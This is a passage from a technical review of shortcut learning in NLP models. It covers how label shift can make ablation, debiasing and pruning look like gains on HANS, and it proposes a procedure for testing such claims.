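Averaging over both labels is better than looking at one, but a pure shift can change the average too. Suppose the model gives each pair an entailment score and answers "entailed" whenever the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of entailed and non-entailed pairs follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

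d = z(entailed accuracy) + z(non-entailed accuracy)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Moving the threshold changes both accuracies but leaves d the same.

The model with accuracies of 95% and 25% has d = 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97. After the ablation, d = 0.52 + 0 = 0.52, so the ablated model is worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. If we instead raised the original model's threshold until it got 50% of the non-entailed pairs right, it would still get 83% of the entailed ones right, for an average of 67%. An ablation is useful only if it does better than this simpler change.

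For GPT-2's "if" and "since" clauses, d is 1.15 in the full model, 1.23 without head 5 in layer 5, and 1.31 without head 11 in layer 4. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, each value has a standard error of about 0.06. Most of the 10.2-point gain from removing head 5 is therefore a shift, and even the larger increase in d from removing head 11 could be noise.

The calculation also gives discouraging results for some retrained models. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, compared three ways to debias BERT: fine-tuning it for 20 epochs instead of three, training it further on about 66,000 examples that a very simple model never learned or learned once and then forgot, and using a product of experts with a weak bias model. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with d calculated from the two halves of HANS.

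| Version of BERT | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, overall | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 1.63 |
| Longer fine-tuning | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 65.8 | 1.88 |
| Extra training on forgotten examples | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 1.54 |
| Product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 0.88 |

The product of experts more than doubled accuracy on the non-entailed half, but overall accuracy rose by only 3 points and d nearly halved. Training on forgotten examples raised overall accuracy by 10 points but barely changed d, so a higher threshold on the ordinary model might have done almost as well. These values of d are rough, because HANS pairs come from 30 templates and their scores may not follow bell curves, and because small changes in an accuracy close to 100% change d a lot. Researchers who have the model's scores can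 avoid assuming bell curves by counting how often the entailed pair scores higher across all combinations of one entailed and one non-entailed pair.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports this trade-off for one debiasing loss, which improved results on the non-entailed HANS pairs but made them significantly worse on the entailed ones.

Erasing a shortcut from the model's internal state can have the same effect. *UNMASK* tests LEACE, which deletes the directions in that state that carry chosen features, here a set of shortcuts. LEACE raised RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 80.5% to 94.9% for lexical overlap, from 30.2% to 59.3% for subsequences and from 40.7% to 63.1% for constituents. But RoBERTa then got so many entailed pairs wrong that its overall HANS accuracy fell from 74.5% to 71.6%.

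A gain in worst-group accuracy, a popular measure of robustness, doesn't rule out such trades either. *UNMASK* also reports results for BERT on online comments, which it divides into 16 groups by whether they are toxic and which of eight identities they mention. A product of experts raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 66.0%, but the average over the 16 groups stayed at about 77.7%, so other groups lost about as much as the weak ones gained. Some users may want that trade, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at recognising toxicity.

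### A test procedure

The steps below guard against label shift and against several other ways of mistaking an ablation for a success.

1. **Check that the model uses the shortcut.** Edit some inputs so that the shortcut disappears but the right answer stays the same, and see whether the predictions change. When *UNMASK* did this for 13 word patterns in film reviews, none of them affected BERT's answers, although all of them predicted the labels. There would have been nothing to gain from ablating them.

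2. **Set aside test data before choosing any components.** Suppose each of BERT's 144 heads did nothing except flip 5% of the answers at random. On 1,000 pairs, the luckiest of them would still seem to add nearly 2 points. Fresh data would expose it.

3. **Test both labels at the same level of overlap.** Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT got 13.3% of non-entailed pairs right when the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, but 83.0% when it contained at least 80% but not all of them. A test that mixes these levels could hide the shortcut. It also helps to include entailed pairs with very few shared words. BERT got only 55.5% of these right, because it tends to answer "not entailed" there, and a general shift toward that answer would make it worse. HANS has no such pairs.

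4. **Use several kinds of bias-conflicting example.** Some ablations in RoBERTa helped on one kind and hurt on another. Improvements can also be very uneven. In *UNMASK*, a product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 9.5% to 54.3% for lexical overlap, but only from 1.4% to 15.3% for subsequences.

5. **Ablate random components of the same type and size, from the same layers.** Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed the half of DistilGPT2's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model got worse at recognising names in text, but removing as many random neurons did more damage. The chosen neurons were evidently not the ones that mattered most for the task.

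6. **Ablate the chosen components together as well as one at a time.** *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a test on eight models, after training meant to concentrate each task in fewer connections. On a task about completing a sentence with the right name, cutting all the connections in the circuit left a median accuracy of 52%, compared with 98% after cutting as many random ones. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut alone.

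7. **Measure ordinary accuracy, again for each label.** LEACE cost BERT about 15 points on MNLI, which would rule it out for most uses whatever it did for HANS.

8. **Repeat the test with other settings and other fine-tuning runs.** *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any ablation, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions, and notes that earlier studies combined them in many different ways. The replacement value alone can decide the result. In *Circuit Condensation*, switching to mean ablation left two models' circuits for one task with an accuracy of 0%, while a third model's circuit still got 92%. Fine-tuning runs matter at least as much. With the same debiasing method and three random seeds, BERT in *UNMASK* scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, a wider spread than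 most ablations produce.

Few studies make all of these checks. Bhaskar and colleagues made several on BERT, and adding the entailed HANS pairs would probably be the easiest way to make their results more conclusive.

### Ablating, retraining or changing the data

Ablation is more likely to debias a model if it removes late components that write a label, like the heads that copied false labels in GPT-J, rather than early ones that extract features, like BERT's word-matchers. Depth is only a rough guide, because heads in the same layer can have opposite effects. In the GPT-2 model trained on MNLI, removing head 9 in layer 4 lowers performance on if-clauses by 12.9 points, while removing head 11 raises it by 7.1. Late ablations can also reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, as two of them did in BERT, and self-repair can make a late head look less important than it is.

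Cutting a path, or connection, between components is more precise than removing a whole component. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) recommends this approach because a single component often does several jobs, and each connection may serve only some of them. The best evidence for this comes from Laya, where blocking attention to the option names worked much better than ablating whole heads. But cutting paths requires a much larger search. BERT-base has 156 heads and MLP layers but more than 11,000 direct connections between them. A path can also carry both the shortcut and the evidence for the better answer, as the links between matching words probably do in BERT.

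Retraining after the ablation can improve the result further, as it did when Marks and colleagues retrained their profession classifier without the gender features. However, their method uses sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of computing power to train.

Retraining may also bring the shortcut back. Lo and colleagues also removed half the neurons of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and its F1 score for recognising names (a measure that combines missed names and false alarms) dropped from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining, it recovered to 0.915. The information about place names had moved to other neurons, often in earlier layers, and some of these had already responded to similar words. DistilBERT needed that information for its task, so retraining strongly rewarded relearning it. Retraining similarly rewards a shortcut that works on most of the training data. It is therefore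 safer to retrain only the parts after the ablation, or to use data with counterexamples, and to repeat the tests for the shortcut afterwards.

Changing the data is the best-supported option if researchers know the shortcut and can write examples where it fails. After training on PAWS pairs, BERT scored 85% on PAWS-QQP. Label shift can't explain this result, because a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score only 69%. But BERT had trained on examples much like those in the test, so the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of shift.

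Automatic methods produce smaller gains. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports gains of up to 13.3 points on HANS from training on a rewritten version of MNLI, but the gain was only 2.9 points for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model.

Changing the training loss can make a model more robust without new data. The best loss in *UNMASK*, a product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of shortcut and label, raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. It lowered MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and accuracy on entailed HANS pairs stayed above 97%, so BERT gave up much less accuracy on one label to gain it on the other than in the results of Rajaee and colleagues. RoBERTa gained only 4 points on HANS. Retraining just the final classifier takes less compute, and it was the best method for the toxic comments. On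 natural language inference, it didn't make BERT more robust and lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points.

These losses don't necessarily remove the shortcut from the network. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured how easily a small classifier could extract features such as word overlap from a model's internal state. Nearly all the debiased models did better on the non-entailed HANS pairs, but the overlap information was easier to extract from them than from the ordinary model. This is a drawback if someone later trains the model on data that reward the shortcut again. The finding also fits the case against removal, because a model can encode how much two sentences overlap and still give the right answer.

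Ablation makes most sense when nobody has bias-conflicting examples, the weights must stay unchanged, or a change must be easy to undo. Even then, researchers need some of these examples to test whether the ablation worked. If they have enough, they should also consider training on some and keeping the rest for testing.

### Pruning for speed

Engineers also prune models to make them smaller and faster, without meaning to change how they generalize. They can miss such a change if they check only accuracy on a standard test set. The BERT subnetworks, for example, lost much of their accuracy on HANS while their MNLI accuracy stayed steady. De Moura Matos and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings, in which pruned networks matched the originals overall but did worse on under-represented groups and were more sensitive to changes in the data.

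The choice of test still matters a great deal in larger models. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that pruned language models tend to hold up on tasks that don't require them to write text but often fail on tasks that do. It warns against using results on the first kind to predict results on the second. Accuracy can miss damage even when a model writes text. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), some pruned versions of Qwen's math and code models gave the correct answer but then failed to stop writing, and these responses still counted as correct.

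The data used to decide what to prune also matter. Pruning methods usually run the model on a sample of text and keep the components that seem important there, so they may discard components that matter only for other text. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) describes a way to reduce this bias. With half of Llama 2 7B removed, average accuracy was 5.7 and 4.9 points higher with this method than with two standard ones. The gains were much smaller when only 20% was removed, which suggests that the bias does the most harm in heavily pruned models.

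Accuracy can also exaggerate the damage. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) studied models with many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. With half its experts removed, GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 75.8% of its original accuracy on math and code problems. But when it was given hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, the number it solved at least once was about the same as before pruning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which kept 92.8% of its accuracy, also solved as many as before. The pruned models could apparently still find the answers but found them less often. Counting problems solved at least once can't replace tests like HANS, because a model that guesses between two labels will soon pick the right one.

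We know of no study that prunes a current model for speed and then reports results for both labels on a test of a known shortcut. Anyone planning to deploy a pruned model could run such a test before and after pruning. They should try several pruning seeds, because the best and worst of the BERT subnetworks differed only in their seed.
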